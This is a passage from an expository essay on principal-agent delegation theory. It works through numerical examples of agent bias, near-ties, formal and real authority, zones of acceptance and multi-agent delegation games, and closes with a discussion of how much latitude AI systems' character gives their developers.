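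Delegation has this advantage only if the principal leaves the agent's decision alone. When an agent with a bias of 0.1 chooses 0.6, the principal can infer that the state is 0.5 and will be tempted to change the decision. An agent who expects this will choose something higher, and is then again only advising the principal. The formal right to decide can therefore differ from effective control. Aghion and Tirole developed this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A principal who deals with many agents in turn may resist the temptation to keep their trust. Alonso and Matouschek (2007) studied such a principal in *Relational Delegation* and found that when the bias is small, letting the agent choose freely up to a threshold is best for almost all distributions of the state.

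### Yes-or-no decisions

When the only choice is whether to accept or reject something, a principal can do as well by following the agent's advice as by delegating the decision. In the model of *Accept or Reject*, this holds for a principal with no information of its own, because there is no middle option for the principal to choose instead.

A yes-or-no choice also gives a simpler test of how much difference in weights is acceptable. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, uses child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an example. An algorithm there scores reports of maltreatment, and social workers decide on the cases that it doesn't send straight to investigation. Suppose the county gives a weight of 0.2 to avoiding needless investigations and 0.8 to avoiding missed cases, so it should investigate whenever the probability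 of maltreatment is above 0.2. A social worker who finds investigations burdensome, and gives the two aims weights of 0.4 and 0.6, investigates only when the probability is above 0.4. The county and the social worker disagree when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.4, a range as wide as the gap in their weights.

Xu considers an agent who receives one of two private signals. Delegating is strictly better for the principal only if one signal leads to a probability below the range where the two disagree and the other leads to a probability above it. If a home visit would move the probability to either 0.1 or 0.6, the social worker does what the county would want in both cases, despite their different weights. If it would move the probability only to 0.1 or 0.3, the social worker never investigates, and the county should decide for itself.

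A little more knowledge can therefore make a biased agent worse. Suppose the algorithm's score puts the probability at 0.5. If the social worker learns nothing more, she investigates, as the county would. If a visit will move the probability to either 0.35 or 0.65, she drops the case at 0.35, when the county would still want an investigation. If the visit instead moved it to 0.1 or 0.9, she and the county would agree again. Xu proves that the principal's payoff from delegating can fall as the agent becomes better informed, but never falls as the agent's preferences move closer to the principal's.

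### Delegating every decision or only some

In all these models, the principal knows what kind of decision the agent will face. Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should be willing to let an agent decide, whatever the decision is. Under their Theorem 3.4, the agent must strictly prefer one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning exactly what the agent believes and values.

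The proof uses any disagreement to construct a decision that the principal would regret delegating. Suppose that in some circumstances the agent prefers act $b$ and the principal, knowing everything about the agent, prefers act $a$. The agent then faces a choice between two plans, one leading to $a$ in those circumstances and the other to $b$, that are identical in all other circumstances. The agent picks the plan with $b$, and the principal would have done better to pick the other. The theorem requires the set of possible acts to be rich enough to contain such plans.

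If a principal and an agent share the same beliefs and add up weighted scores, and the options can include every possible trade-off, their weights must be proportional for the agent never to do harm. This is consistent with the range of acceptable weights shrinking as the number of decisions grows. But the theorem counts the loss of a penny the same as the loss of a fortune. It shows that an imperfect agent would do harm on some possible decision, but not how likely that decision is or how serious the harm would be.

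A principal can accept much larger differences when delegating only a limited class of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues give an example involving beliefs. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will get a chance to buy, at some unknown price, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The agent's estimate will be either 60% or 40%, but the principal thinks the agent is so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. If the estimate is 60% and the price is 0.90, the agent refuses a ticket that the principal would buy if told the estimate. Even so, the principal expects to do at least as well at every price by letting the agent decide as by deciding alone. At 0.90 the principal alone would also refuse the ticket, and at 0.50 the agent buys it only when the principal would consider rain certain given the agent's estimate.

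The principal can also accept some bad decisions if the good ones outweigh them on average. They didn't in the example of Alice's box from the first section, where letting Bob decide lowered her average from 2 to 1.92. After Bob's clue about the contents, the box's expected value to Alice is −1, 1.5 or 5.5. If opening the box were worth 0.9 more to Bob than to Alice, or 1.4 less, he would still open it exactly when she would want him to. But in half of cases, his bonus of 4 makes him open every box, so Alice averages 2, the same as if she had decided alone. In the other half, his penalty of 3 makes him leave the box shut when its expected value to her is 1.5, which lowers her average to 1.83.

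Another box example in the paper doesn't support the conclusion Herrmann and colleagues draw from it. The box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 with equal probability. Its average value is −12.5, so Alice would leave it shut and get nothing. Bob again learns one amount the box does not hold, but he values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus the square root of its size, so the four amounts are worth −20, 5, 10 and 15 to him. He opens the box if he has ruled out −400 or 25, and leaves it shut otherwise. This gives Alice an average of 275/12, or about 22.9, before any fee.

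Given the payoffs in the paper's own table, Alice should not delegate to Bob for a fixed fee of 50, although the paper concludes that she should. She loses about 27 on average if she always pays the fee, and about 2 if she pays only when Bob opens the box, as the table assumes. The paper bases its conclusion on a score that adds the value of right decisions and subtracts the value of wrong ones. For a box worth 100, a right decision scores 100 and a wrong one scores −100, a difference of 200, although Alice's payoffs from the two differ by only 100. The scores in the appendix therefore count the benefit of better decisions twice and the fee once, and those in the main text leave the fee out.

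The clue protected Alice from the loss of 400, although the paper credits Bob's aversion to risk. With the same clue and Alice's own values, Bob would have opened the box only after ruling out −400, for an average of 29.2. His own values take square roots, which shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so he also opens it after ruling out 25, when its average value to her is −25. This lowers her overall average by 6.25, but his information is worth more than four times that amount. The example still shows that delegation can benefit a principal whose agent has different values, as long as the fee is below 22.9.

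Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who can't do such calculations in advance could learn from experience, sometimes delegating and sometimes not, and gradually favouring whichever has given better results. They recommend this only where the stakes are low and the decisions repeat.

### Choosing the most similar agent

In the standard case, a principal choosing among equally informed agents should pick the one with the smallest bias, because the principal's loss rises with bias, with or without a cap. Political scientists call this the ally principle. It is a standard prediction in research on how legislatures control government agencies.

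But some agents usually know more than others. Models such as the one by Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) represent a less expert agent as one who sometimes fails to learn the state. Suppose one doctor has a bias of 20 mg and always finds out the patient's ideal dose, while another has a bias of only 5 mg but finds it out half the time. If each doctor can choose the dose freely, the patient's average loss is 400 with the first and 442 with the second. The second doctor is slightly worse because the missing information adds more to the loss than the first doctor's extra bias does.

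A more knowledgeable agent isn't always better for the principal either. Suppose a doctor with a bias of 9 mg can tell only which of five equal bands, each 20 mg wide, contains the patient's ideal dose. If the patient permits only the five midpoints, at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 mg, the doctor always picks the right one, because the doctor's favourite dose is 9 mg above it and 11 mg below the next. The average loss is 33. If a doctor with the same bias knew the exact ideal dose, the average loss would be 71 even under the best cap. Restricted to the five midpoints, that doctor would often pick the one above the right one. Anesi and Seidmann prove that with at least four states, and any bias that is neither very small nor very large, some agent who can't tell certain states apart serves the principal better than a full expert.

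### When a biased agent is better

The ally principle can fail when the agent has to work to learn the state. An agent who can always choose a safe compromise has less reason to investigate. The principal can give the agent more reason by banning the compromise, but an unbiased agent's favourite compromise is also the principal's, so the ban hurts both of them whenever the investigation fails.

Ball and Gao found that a small bias makes this threat less harmful to the principal. A doctor with a bias of 5 mg who learns nothing would like to prescribe 105 mg, while the patient would like 100. If the patient bans doses between 100 and 111 mg, an uninformed doctor prescribes 100, the closest allowed dose to 105, which is worse for the doctor and ideal for the patient. The ban sometimes moves an informed doctor a few milligrams further from the right dose, but the patient can gain more from the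 doctor's extra effort to learn the dose than they lose from these errors. Ball and Gao prove that when the effort of learning falls within a certain range, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to an unbiased one.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason to hire someone who disagrees. In one example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, only one of which will work. Everyone gains 1 if the minister picks the right one. A minister who is 80% sure can gain only 0.2 by finding out for certain, but one who thinks the odds are even can gain 0.5. If finding out reduces the minister's own payoff by 0.3, only the undecided minister will do it.

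In the example, the undecided minister is always at least as good as any other. Their main model lets the agent choose what kind of information to gather, so an agent with different views also makes different decisions. The best agent then leans the same way as the principal, but less strongly. They show that hiring someone with suitably different preferences can achieve the same result as hiring someone with different beliefs, and that either is typically better than restricting the agent's options.

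An adviser who doesn't make the decision may also investigate more to persuade the principal. Ilinov and colleagues attribute this argument to Che and Kartik (2009) but doubt that it holds generally. An adviser who could choose what to look for might gather different evidence instead of more.

Other exceptions arise because people outside the relationship respond to the agent's values. Ball and Gao cite Rogoff (1985) for the case of a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Suppose society wants zero inflation and output 2% above normal, and weights the squared deviations from these targets equally. Each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by one percentage point. A banker with society's weights will therefore be tempted to create some inflation once people have agreed their wages. People foresee this and demand higher wages, so society gets 2%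 inflation and no extra output on average.

A banker who puts more weight on inflation is less tempted, and people know it. But that banker will also do less to steady output after an economic shock. If shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, society's average loss is as follows.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as society) | 2% | 5.0 |
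| 0.76 | 0.6% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 4.0 |

Society does best with a central banker whose weight on inflation is about 1.5 times its own. Even a central banker who cares only about inflation is better for society than one who shares its weights.

Competition can have a similar effect, which economists call strategic delegation. Suppose two firms each decide how much to produce at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 22 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. Suppose instead that one owner hires a manager who values every unit sold at 3 more than the profit it brings. That firm produces 6 units, the rival cuts back to 3 because the extra output lowers the price, and the owner's profit rises to 18. The rival's cutback more than offsets the owner's loss from the manager's different objective.

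But the rival's owner can do the same. If both owners choose their managers' objectives this way, each manager values a sale at 2.4 above its profit, and each firm produces 4.8 units and sees its profit fall to 11.5. Both owners would prefer that neither had done it. Which direction of bias helps an owner also depends on the kind of competition. Where firms set prices and tend to follow each other's increases, an owner gains from a manager who cares less about sales. In either case, the rival has no reason to respond unless it knows the manager's objective and believes the owner won't secretly overrule it.

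## Who controls the outcome when the agent decides

Suppose a parent leaves a child's savings with a trustee who weighs growth against risk exactly as the parent does. The trustee's weights determine every investment, but the parent loses nothing because those weights happen to match the parent's own. If the parent later becomes more cautious, and the trust deed lets nobody instruct the trustee, the savings stay where they are.

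A party's control is how much the outcome would change if that party's weights changed while the other's stayed fixed. The parent has no control, even though the value loss is zero. Most principals keep some control, but they can easily give part of it away in decisions they hardly care about.

### Influence through near-ties

A company's shipping clerk sends each order by rail or by truck, and the company cares only about cost and speed. Let $d$ be how much better rail is than truck for the company on an order, so $d$ is negative when truck is better. Suppose $d$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The clerk knows $d$ but likes trains, so he or she adds a bonus $e$ to rail's value on every order.

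The clerk now picks rail whenever $d$ is above $-e$, which happens in a share $\tfrac12+\tfrac e2$ of cases instead of half. The choice is wrong for the company only when $d$ lies between $-e$ and 0. Averaged over all orders, the company loses

$$\int_0^e \frac{x}{2}\,dx=\frac{e^2}{4}.$$

If a truck is always worth zero, a perfect clerk earns the company 1/4 per order on average, while using the same method for every order earns it nothing. The bonus therefore costs the company a fraction $e^2$ of that gain.

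| Clerk's bonus | Rail's share of orders | Value the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The share of orders the agent moves to rail grows in proportion to the bonus, and the cost to the company grows with the square of the bonus. Disagreements and losses grew in the same way with the angle between the weights when that angle was small. The bonus first changes the decisions where the options were closest in value, so no other way of moving 5% of the orders to rail would cost the company less.

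With a bonus of 0.1, the company still has most of the control. If its preferences reversed and the clerk knew it, 90% of the choices would change, compared with 10% if the clerk came to prefer trucks by 0.1.

The company would have trouble detecting the bonus from its results. Suppose it knows what an unbiased clerk would achieve and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 780 orders if it counted how often the clerk picks rail, and about 130,000 if it tracked only the average value per order.

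These figures assume that the clerk knows $d$ exactly, has only two methods to choose from, always adds the same bonus and would otherwise choose as the company wants. They also depend on how common near-ties are. For a bonus of 0.1, other distributions of $d$ between −1 and 1 give the following results.

| Spread of the company's value difference | Rail's share of orders | Value the company loses |
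|---|---|---|
| Near-ties common (most likely at zero, falling steadily to nothing at −1 and 1) | 59.5% | 2.8% |
| All differences equally likely | 55% | 1% |
| Near-ties rare (least likely at zero, rising steadily towards −1 and 1) | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| No difference smaller than 0.1 | 50% | 0 |

If the company valued the options for every order exactly equally, the clerk would decide every outcome and the company would lose nothing. An agent's influence therefore depends on which decisions it handles as well as on its values.

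Over 1,000 orders, the original clerk sends about 550 by rail instead of 500. A clerk whose bonus favored rail on half the orders and trucks on the other half would cost the company just as much, but rail would still get about 500 orders because the changes would cancel out. The bonuses shift the total only if they mostly favor the same option.

The near-ties may also fall in the same years. If $d$ depends only on the price of fuel, it is the same for every order in a given year. The clerk's bonus then changes no orders in 95% of years and every order in the other 5%. The averages stay at 55% and 1%, but in those 5% of years the company loses an average of 0.05 per order, 20 times its long-run average of 0.0025.

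Correlation matters even more when an outcome depends on the total number of decisions that go one way. Suppose 1,001 companies use the same software to ship one order each, and the railway will keep its line open only if it gets most of the orders. Without a bonus for rail, the line has a 50% chance of staying open. If the software adds a bonus of 0.1 and the companies' circumstances are independent, the chance rises to 99.9%, though each company still loses only 1%. If all the companies face the same $d$, the chance is 55%.

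### Effects on people outside the relationship

People who live beside the road may care whether an order goes by truck or rail even when the company finds the two almost equally good. Suppose the noise and fumes from each truck harm them by 2, and the company gives this harm no weight. The clerk who adds 0.1 to rail moves one order in twenty off the road. Averaged over all orders, the residents gain 0.1 per order and the company loses 0.0025, one fortieth as much.

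If a clerk liked trucks by the same amount, the company would lose the same 0.0025 and the residents would lose 0.1. The company has no reason to prefer one clerk to the other, and little reason to look for a third who has no bonus. For the residents, the difference between the first two clerks is 0.2 per order.

Two agents with equal value losses may treat outsiders very differently, because value loss uses only the principal's weights. The model also doesn't imply that agents should have such bonuses. A clerk who helps the residents is still spending the company's money on something it didn't ask for, and a clerk with worse motives has the same opportunity to do so.

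### Formal and real authority

The company could take back any order, so the clerk's influence also depends on what the company knows. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. All the projects look alike at first, and some would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick one blindly.

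The boss learns what every project is worth with probability $p$, and the subordinate does so with probability $q$. The boss's favourite project is worth $B$ to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average. The number $\alpha$ measures how far their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the boss gets

$$pB+(1-p)q\,\alpha B$$

on average if she keeps the right to decide, and

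$$q\,\alpha B+(1-q)pB$$

if she gives it away.

Suppose $B$ is 100, $\alpha$ is 0.9, and the boss learns the facts 30% of the time and the subordinate 80%. If the boss keeps formal authority, she makes her own choice in 30% of cases. In another 56%, only the subordinate knows the facts, and she approves whatever he proposes. In the remaining 14%, nothing happens. She averages 80.4, compared with 78 if she delegates. The gap is small because formal authority matters only when both of them know the facts and want different things.

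She would approve his proposals even if $\alpha$ were 0.2, since an average of 20 is better than no project. So a subordinate can have a great deal of real authority without sharing many of the boss's interests. This assumes that his favourite project does not harm her on average. If some of the projects he might propose would hurt her, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't one of them.

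When the boss gives up the formal right to decide, the subordinate works harder, because she can no longer discard what he finds. If he then learned the facts 90% of the time and she only 20%, she would average 83, more than the 80.4 she got by keeping control. Aghion and Tirole conclude that bosses are more likely to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate. In the shipping example, these could include near-ties that matter a lot to the residents.

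Bosses can also lose real authority without delegating it. One with many subordinates has less time to investigate each proposal, and one who faces an urgent decision may approve it after a cursory look. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should overload its bosses somewhat, because subordinates then trust that their work won't go to waste. Subordinates wouldn't believe a boss who merely promised not to interfere.

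Real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate misses the proposals that the subordinate never made because they would have failed. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at whom the decisions benefit and whom people in the organisation try to win over. Who holds real authority can also matter to outsiders who suffer harm. In 1997, Aghion and Tirole reported growing support among legal specialists for basing liability on real authority. Under that rule, a parent company with few subsidiaries would be more liable for what one of them does, because it can watch each of them closely.

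### Zones of indifference and acceptance

An agent may also refuse an instruction. Herbert Simon's *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) defines accepting authority as letting someone else's decision guide one's behaviour, whatever one thinks of its merits. The management writer Chester Barnard had earlier argued that authority rests on the subordinate's consent, and he called the range of orders a subordinate follows without question the zone of indifference. Simon took over the idea and renamed it the zone of acceptance, according to Wikiwand's *Administrative Behavior*.

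*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) uses the zone to distinguish an employment contract from a sale. In a sale, the two sides agree on exactly what the seller will do. In employment, the worker agrees to let the boss choose later from a limited set of tasks. Suppose that each day one of two tasks is worth 10 to the boss and the other 4, with equal chances of which is which. A contract that fixed one task in advance would be worth 7 a day on average to the boss, while one that let the boss choose each morning would be worth 10. If the worker only slightly prefers one of the tasks, a small increase in pay makes both sides better off with the flexible contract.

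Compliance can make a boss's control look greater than it is. Suppose a worker's own preference between two tasks is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the worker obeys any order unless it requires a sacrifice of more than 0.4. If orders are unrelated to these preferences, the worker obeys 70% of them. But in 30% of cases, the order is for a task the worker strongly prefers and would have done anyway. The boss's wishes determine the outcome only in the other 40% of cases, where the worker doesn't care much.

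*The Concept of Authority* uses Simon's idea to explain how subordinates can consent to authority while superiors make the final decision. Different considerations apply at the boundary of the zone and inside it. In the example, the worker's values set the boundary at 0.4, and the boss's values determine which task is chosen within it. An observer who saw only routine orders would wrongly conclude that the boss controlled everything.

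The principal can have a zone too. Suppose the shipping company checks every order but overrules the clerk only when the clerk's choice would lose it more than 0.1. Even if the clerk always chose rail, 55% of orders would go by rail, the same as with a clerk who had a bonus of 0.1. The company's tolerance limits the clerk's influence however strong the clerk's preference is, as long as the company can see how much it would lose from each choice.

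Indifference may not be why people obey. According to *Barnard's Regret* (Dubnick and Justice, 2014), Barnard himself came to think that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations better than executive authority does. Dubnick and Justice propose ethical acceptance in place of self-interested indifference. The two explanations differ on which tasks people will refuse. An indifferent worker refuses tasks that are unpleasant enough, while a worker who feels a duty to the organisation might do very unpleasant work but refuse an easy task that seemed wrong.

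### Choosing which options to present

An agent who can't make the final decision may still determine the outcome by choosing which options the principal sees. The donor from earlier sections puts a weight of 0.7 on health and values project D at 7.1, A at 6.9, B at 6 and C at 4.1. An officer with a weight of 0.95 on health prefers A. If the officer leaves D off the list, the donor, choosing freely by their own weights, picks A and loses only 0.2.

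Steering the donor to an option they dislike is harder. An officer who wanted C would have to present it alone, because the donor prefers every other project. If the donor insists on seeing at least two, the officer's best choice is to offer B and C. The donor then picks B, at a loss of 1.1.

Longer lists of options give the agent more control over the outcome. Suppose there are ten options, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the principal and an unrelated random amount to the agent. The agent knows all ten, but the principal sees only those the agent shortlists.

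| Who decides | Principal's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| The principal, from all ten | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| The principal, from the agent's three favourites | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| The principal, from three that the agent picks strategically | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| The agent alone | 0.50 | 0.91 |

An agent that lists its favourite options for the principal to choose from already does better than the principal, even though the principal makes the final choice. A strategic agent does better still by listing the option it wants alongside two that the principal likes less. This works unless the agent's favourite is one of the principal's bottom two. The agent has to know the principal's values to do this, so teaching an agent one's preferences can increase its influence as well as its usefulness.

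Unrelated values are an extreme case, and a principal who suspected the trick could search for other options. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the party without formal authority chooses which projects' values to reveal. The subordinate may even hide information that would help the boss investigate. Suppose the boss's favourite project is worth half as much to the subordinate as his own favourite, and he expects to learn the facts 80% of the time. He then does better if the boss stays uninformed.

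### Several principals with an agent each

So far, one agent has served one principal. Often, though, several principals each have their own agent, and the outcome depends on what all the agents do. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this case. In a delegation game, only the agents act, and each combination of their actions gives a payoff to every agent and every principal. Welfare is the average payoff. The paper distinguishes problems of control, where an agent doesn't do what its own principal wants, from problems of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. In this sense of control, the trustee in the opening example would score perfectly.

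In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 on the motorway, or 3 if the other car also takes it. It gets 2 on the beachfront, or 0 if the other car also takes it. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other one does, so both take it and get 3. If one of them took the beachfront, they would average 4. If each passenger's payoffs are identical to their car's, the cars are perfectly loyal to their passengers, but the passengers still average 3 instead of 4.

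Sourbut and colleagues divide both kinds of problem into alignment and capabilities, which gives four measures. Each is at most 1.

| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's payoffs and its principal's, on a common scale | 1 if the payoffs are identical, 0.16 if the passenger values the beachfront at 6 and the motorway at 2 |
| Individual capability | What an agent gets and the best and worst it could get, given what the others do | 1, since each car makes its best reply |
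| Collective alignment | Each agent's payoffs and those of the group | 0.35 |
| Collective capabilities | The agents' welfare, the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome | 0 if both take the motorway, 1 if they take turns |

An equilibrium is a situation in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. To calculate individual alignment, one shifts each party's payoffs to average zero, rescales both sets to the same overall size, halves the distance between them and subtracts the result from 1. With straight-line distance, which Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, this gives $1-\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of payoffs. The subtracted term, $\sin(\theta/2)$, is the same function of the angle as the EPIC distance.

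Their main theorem limits how far the principals' welfare, $\hat w$, can fall below its highest possible level, $\hat w_\star$:

$$\hat w_\star-\hat w\ \le\ \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-IA_i)+r\bigl[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-CC)(w_\star-w_0)\bigr]+R.$$

The sum adds the $n$ agents' individual misalignments, $1-IA_i$, giving more weight to agents whose principals have stronger preferences, $\hat m_i$. The square brackets contain two losses in the agents' own welfare. The first is the gap between their welfare in the worst equilibrium when nobody makes mistakes, $w_0$, and in the worst equilibrium given their actual mistakes, $w_\epsilon$. The second is what they lose by failing to cooperate, where $CC$ is their collective capabilities and $w_\star$ is the best welfare they could reach. $K$ depends on how one measures distance, and $r$ converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder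 $R$ is zero if all the agents' payoffs have the same scale relative to their principals', or if all the agents have the same preferences.

Principals with good control over their agents can still get bad outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose almost all of the possible welfare even when their agents are perfectly aligned and capable and have nearly identical preferences. The traveller's dilemma shows how. Two people each name a number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, with no adjustment if they match. Both would like the numbers to be high, but each gains by going one below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to say 2.

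Sourbut and colleagues show that failure on any one of the four measures can ruin the outcome. Perfect scores on individual alignment and both kinds of capability ensure that no principal could do better without another doing worse. But they don't ensure the highest welfare, for a reason directly related to influence.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have an assistant, and the assistants must agree on one restaurant. The first is worth 3 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and the second is worth 4 to Ben and nothing to Ann. Ann's assistant doubles all her values when it records them. It still makes the same choices for Ann alone, and its individual alignment is still perfect. But the assistants now compare 6 for the first restaurant with 4 for the second, so they choose the first, and the principals get an average value of 1.5 instead of 2. The scale of the weights, which doesn't matter with a single agent,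 determines whose preferences count for more when agents compromise.

In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Sourbut and colleagues judged alignment more important than capabilities in these games because coordinating is easy when games are so small. The theorem's limit on losses became looser in larger games. They also found alignment much easier to estimate from limited data than capabilities. An observer can compare payoffs directly, but judging capabilities requires knowing how well the agents could have done, alone and together.

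In the model, every principal has exactly one agent, and the principals don't act themselves. The average excludes people without an agent, such as beachfront residents who may care which road the cars take.

### How much latitude AI systems have

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that companies building AI systems have a large influence of this kind. They define character as the stable dispositions that affect how a system behaves when a situation is ambiguous or considerations conflict. They expect AI systems to take part in almost all of the world's most important decisions, sometimes with unclear or contradictory instructions. They also argue that even where one conversation has a modest effect, the total effect of hundreds of millions of conversations could be enormous.

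They also set out the main argument against their view. Competition may force companies to build whatever sells, or to let customers choose the character they want, and human instructions limit the influence an AI's character still has. Character matters less when a task has a correct answer that people can check, and determined users can ignore the system's objections, rewrite its instructions or retrain it. For example, an AI adviser might nudge a company to spend more of its computing power on safety research, but people would still decide, and market forces and the leadership's priorities would matter far more.

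MacAskill and Davidson accept that this greatly narrows the possible effect of character. They first reply that the constraints are loose. Companies with very different cultures survive in the same market, and the leading chatbots already differ from each other. There may be only a few leading AI companies, or one, and if AI advances very quickly, competition may not have time to remove choices that make little difference to profits. Users' instructions are loose too. Someone who asks an AI system how to vote may have only weak views on the candidates and on how to think about the question, and would be happy with many different answers.

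The near-tie model supports this part of the argument. Competition penalises a biased system for the value its customers lose, and as the bias gets smaller, that loss shrinks much faster than the bias's influence. A system with a bonus of 0.1 is only 1% less valuable to its users, and many might not notice. Since every copy of a system can have the same bonus, the effects can add up as they did for the railway. Under the model, though, the argument requires the systems to have consistent leanings, which experimenters have tried to measure in language models. Enough users must also be close to indifferent, and rival or customised systems must not lean the other way and cancel the effect.

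Their second reply is that some changes could bring large benefits while barely reducing competitiveness. Constitutional crises are so rare that the market hardly tests how an AI system would behave in one. In one of their scenarios, a general planning a coup tells an AI system to make a new regiment loyal to him alone. This kind of influence differs from settling near-ties, because the general loses a great deal if the system refuses, though the company that sells the system loses little. The order falls outside the system's zone of acceptance, and the developer has largely determined where that zone ends.

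The constraints may also depend on earlier choices. If people get used to AI systems that refuse to help with unethical plans, they may be shocked by one that doesn't, and companies will build what people expect. If they get used to systems that do anything legal, that could become the norm instead. MacAskill and Davidson think either norm could last. They support these claims with reasoning and imagined cases, and don't estimate the size of the effects.

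Their last reply is about governments, which they expect to make demands about AI character once AI systems are powerful enough to threaten them. They suggest settling in advance on behaviour that a broad coalition of powerful parties could accept, and letting those parties verify it. In their example, country B is six months behind country A in AI. B threatens to attack A's data centres because it doesn't know whether A's systems would obey an order to depose B's leaders. If both countries had negotiated and checked the rules the systems follow, B would know which orders the systems would refuse.

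## Calculations on real and simulated choice problems

Near-ties let an agent influence outcomes with almost no loss to the principal, but invented examples can't show how common near-ties are. To find out how much weights matter in practice, researchers have applied different weights to the same options, taken from real decisions or generated by computer. In the 1970s, several of them concluded that the exact weights hardly matter.

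### The case for equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes tests that Dawes and Corrigan had published five years earlier. In one test, they predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by other students. They standardised the measures to have the same average and spread, and set the direction of each so that higher scores predicted better grades. They then combined the measures using 10,000 sets of random positive weights. The predictions from these weights had an average correlation of 0.51 with the students' real grades, compared with 0.60 for equal weights.

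| What the weights had to predict | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights estimated from other cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of Illinois students | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Equal weights even did better than weights estimated from data in the two student examples, because weights estimated from a small sample reflect chance patterns that don't recur in the next one. Estimated weights did clearly better only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases to estimate them from.

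Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, traces the explanation to a theorem Wilks proved in 1938. If there are enough predictors and they are positively correlated, almost any weighted sum of them gives the same prediction. A student who does well on one test usually does well on the others, so it makes little difference which test counts most. For people interested solely in prediction, Wainer advised giving every predictor the right sign, dropping the doubtful ones, standardising the rest and adding them up.

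Differences in weights matter little even when the attributes are unrelated. If two attributes are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the correlation between two parties' totals is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. When one party weights the attributes equally and the other weights them 3 to 1, the angle is 26.6° and the correlation is 0.89. If the second party's weights are 5 to 1, the correlation is 0.83, and it can't fall below 0.71 as long as those weights are positive.

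### Why efficient options are different

McClelland accepted these results but denied that they apply to decisions. Test scores and grades are positively correlated across all applicants to a graduate school, but an admissions committee doesn't need a formula to prefer an applicant who is better on both. The hard cases are applicants with high scores and low grades, or the reverse. Among efficient options with only two attributes, more of one always means less of the other.

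If $\rho$ is the correlation between two standardised attributes and the principal's weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the correlation between the principal's totals and those of an agent with equal weights is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2\,[\,1-2(1-\rho)\,w(1-w)\,]}}.$$

For a principal with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, this gives the following results.

| Correlation between the attributes | Correlation between the totals | Variance that equal weights explain |
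|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 57% |
| −0.93 (options on a circular arc) | 0.35 | 12.4% |

The principal's total, $0.75x_1+0.25x_2$, equals $0.5(x_1+x_2)+0.25(x_1-x_2)$. Equal weights capture only the first term. When the attributes trade off against each other, their sum varies little between options, so most of the variation in the principal's total comes from the second term.

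McClelland expected correlations between −0.7 and −1 in typical two-attribute decisions. Among eight undominated cars in one data set, quality and low cost had a correlation of −0.87. With more attributes, the average correlation can't be as negative, because a gain on one attribute can be offset by losses on several others. The lowest possible average for $k$ attributes with equal correlations is $-1/(k-1)$. A Massachusetts school board was considering six ways to divide a fixed budget among four subjects. The average correlation across these allocations was −0.33, which is the limit for four attributes.

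An agent can still choose well when the correlation is low. On the arc, the agent that explains only 12.4% of the variance obtains 90% of the best total, as calculated earlier with the cosine rule. Choosing one option requires accuracy only among the top options, whereas predicting scores requires getting every option roughly right, including those nobody would pick.

The agent who does better at one of the two tasks can even do worse at the other. Suppose the principal's weights are 0.65 and 0.35 and the options lie on the arc. The totals of an agent who ignores the second attribute have a correlation of 0.93 with the principal's, compared with a little over 0.5 for an agent with equal weights. But the first agent picks an option worth 88% of the best total, while the second picks one worth 96%. The agent who ignores the second attribute ranks most of the arc correctly and goes wrong only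 near the top, where errors affect the choice. The equal-weights agent gets the poor options in the wrong order, but its favourite is close to the principal's.

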